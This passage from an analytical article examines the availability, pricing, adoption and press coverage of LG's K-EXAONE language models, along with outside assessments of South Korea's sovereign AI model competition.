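FriendliAI then charged for the service. On 23 February, LLM Stats listed prices of $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. It also gave an input limit of about 32,800 tokens, an eighth of what the model can handle. Its K-EXAONE entry has several errors, so these figures may be wrong too. At the listed prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would have cost less than one cent.

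By June, FriendliAI's page for K-EXAONE listed only dedicated endpoints, where the customer rents whole GPUs, so the pay-per-token service seems to have ended between late February and June. In September, FriendliAI also listed a container, a software package that customers run on their own machines.

The change matters most to small users. If a dedicated endpoint needs four H200 chips at $4 an hour each, one hour costs $16, as much as 2,000 of the requests described above. A company with steady traffic might save money this way, but a student with 20 test questions would not. FriendliAI hasn't said why it dropped the cheaper option. Low demand is one possible explanation, since a host has to keep expensive chips ready for a model even when no one is using it.

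No other company appears to have offered the first K-EXAONE as a public service. Artificial Analysis had no speed or price data for it in August or October 2026. It normally gets this data by testing services that anyone can pay to use, which suggests that there were none to test. The missing data doesn't show that K-EXAONE is slow or unused, because Artificial Analysis can't measure models running on companies' private servers. The lack of a public service may also explain why K-EXAONE's recent index scores are estimates, since new tests are much harder to run without one.

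### The free API for K-EXAONE 2.5

LG took a different approach with K-EXAONE 2.5, announcing a free API at an Nvidia event in Seoul on 9 November 2026. The API lets other programs send requests to the model. 황 reports that developers, start-ups, other companies and research institutes could get access through LG's platform and use the model for research and in their own services. LG was also considering using Dynamo, Nvidia's software for running models more efficiently.

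It is unclear whether LG has published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.5. 황 describes the API but doesn't mention a download. LG presents 2.5 as a test of its technology before the third-round model, so it may be saving the next public release for that model.

A start-up that downloads K-EXAONE 2.0 can keep using it even if LG stops supporting it. If it uses an API instead, LG can change the model, start charging or end the service, and 황 doesn't report any promise about how long the API will stay free. A start-up that relied on 2.5 could fall back on the older 2.0, but it would need 16 H200 chips or someone willing to host the model.

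### Who uses it

FriendliAI names only one user of K-EXAONE, its developer LG AI Research. In a customer story, FriendliAI says the laboratory deployed the model on its platform, saved several weeks of work and saw traffic triple, but doesn't give the starting level or the period. Woohyung Lim of LG AI Research mentions satisfied customers for both K-EXAONE and the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE, without naming any.

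The two ministries that use LG's technology for safety reports and drug reviews run EXAONE 4.5, not K-EXAONE. Readers of LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0 announcement could easily miss this, because it describes both ministries' systems under a heading about K-EXAONE's expansion and names EXAONE 4.5 only in the text below.

LG's industrial examples also involve models other than K-EXAONE. Nam (2026) reports in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* that LG presented three at a company event in September. They were EXAONE Tabular for factory data, EXAONE Omni-Inspect for finding defects in components and EXAONE Discovery for science. LG said that EXAONE Discovery had screened 420,000 substances in a day and found one that could help prevent hair loss, a search that usually takes 22 months. These models may share some technology with K-EXAONE, but their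 results aren't evidence that anyone has adopted K-EXAONE.

LG's emphasis on such specialised models fits its view of the market. Lim told the audience that the world already had many good general-purpose models, and that AI proves its value in industry through tangible results. K-EXAONE has produced few such results outside LG so far.

### Coverage that repeats LG's announcements

Much of the English-language coverage in January repeated LG's claims. These articles all relied on the same announcement, so a large number of them does not necessarily show wide international interest.

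Some claims became less accurate as they spread. MEXC's *LG's K-Exaone breaks into the world's top 10 AI models*, a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, leaves out that K-EXAONE ranked seventh on the Intelligence Index among open-weight models only. A reader would think it had beaten all but six of the world's models, including closed ones. The article also gives K-EXAONE's score on LG's safety test as 97.38, while Digital Today reported 97.83, so someone probably swapped two digits.

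FriendliAI's praise isn't independent either, since it was LG's partner and wanted people to use its service. Its launch post says that K-EXAONE beats Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b in reasoning and in understanding long texts. LG's own results support this for gpt-oss-120b on long texts, but not for Qwen3, which scored higher than K-EXAONE on two of the three long-text tests:

| Test | K-EXAONE | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
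|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 53.5 | 67.0 | 50.7 |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 52.3 | 58.6 | 29.9 |
| Ko-LongBench | 86.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |

The only one that K-EXAONE won against Qwen3 was Ko-LongBench, the Korean test that LG built.

The Chinese technology site IT Home, in *韩国最大基础模型* (2026), reported the release of K-EXAONE 2.0 within hours and noted its size and Apache 2.0 licence. It repeated LG's claims that the model beat China's GLM-5.1 on long texts and tool use, but didn't mention that GLM-5.1 was ahead on most of the other tests on LG's model card. The article shows that the release was news in China, but it doesn't show what Chinese developers thought of the model.

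South Korean reporters offered a little more analysis of 2.0. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Dopamo's 4th Round*, compared the four models in the government project and wrote that LG was aiming at businesses, with safety and reliability as its selling points. They also reported experts' warning that very large models alone would not make South Korea competitive, because users also need smaller models, search technology and tools for documents and speech. The article quotes no developer from abroad, although its headline says that global developers were taking the stage. It quotes Lee Dong-soo, the head of a South Korean AI infrastructure company, who argued that efficient handling of Korean text will matter more as AI agents take on longer tasks. An agent reads and writes text at every step, so small token savings add up. This would favour K-EXAONE's vocabulary, but Lee was speaking about the market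 in general.

### Independent comment

Independent comment on the first K-EXAONE is scarce. Artificial Analysis tested it, and developers such as qimcis and kernelpool wrote about running it, but no detailed outside review of its answers seems to exist. The nearest European assessment is the European Open Source AI Index's entry for EXAONE 4.0.1, an older and much smaller model. K-EXAONE's size made it hard to test, and there was less reason to try after the free month, so the lack of reviews doesn't mean that people disliked it.

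The most substantial outside study is *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), published on 1 September by SemiAnalysis, a US research firm that covers chips and AI. It covers the second round of the competition, and so concerns K-EXAONE 2.0. Kan, Wang and Patel consider South Korea the clear leader in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build and run without depending on foreign companies. They call some of the teams' work surprisingly credible and note that LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT came out. But they also assume that most of their readers have never heard of these companies' AI efforts. K-EXAONE was evidently still not widely known abroad eight months after it reached the trending list, even among people who follow the industry closely.

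Kan and colleagues were much more impressed by the two start-ups, Motif and Upstage, which did better on benchmarks than LG and SK Telecom with models less than half the size. Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China and estimate that all the computing for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 16 points below Motif 3 on the Intelligence Index, and they think a gap of ten points or more almost always means a major difference in ability.

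They were therefore "shocked" when the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG. Motif had come first on benchmarks, but last in both the expert review and the user tests, which together made up 60% of the score. Kan and colleagues object to both:

- Users knew which company had made each model, so they may have favoured famous names.
- Nobody has explained what tasks the users tried or how they judged the answers.
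- The ten experts scored vague categories such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", some of which seem to favour large companies.
- Some experts reportedly worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, even though the project required teams to release it openly.

The first two points are the strongest, because hiding the models' names is easy and would have removed an obvious source of bias. The argument that LG survived because of its name is weaker. Kan and colleagues have no evidence that users favoured famous companies, and they heard about the experts' worries second-hand. They also accept that Motif may have trained its model specifically to do well on benchmarks. The Intelligence Index consists mostly of English tests, while the users were presumably South Korean and may have had good reasons to prefer another model. Without details of the user tests, neither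 explanation can be ruled out.

LG doesn't appear to have replied to SemiAnalysis, but Lim had addressed K-EXAONE 2.0's main weakness two weeks earlier. On 18 August, after LG passed the second round, Lim conceded that the improvement over the first model might look rather gradual. *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전* (박, 2026) reports Lim's explanation that small models can't close the gap with the world's largest technology companies, so LG first had to learn to train and run a very large one. Lim said better performance would follow.

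Motif 3 is a problem for this argument because it scored far higher than K-EXAONE 2.0 despite being much smaller. LG could answer that the larger model has more room to improve, and its own tests of K-EXAONE 2.5 in November show large gains from further training. Those gains would be more convincing if outsiders had confirmed them, which they can now do through the free API.
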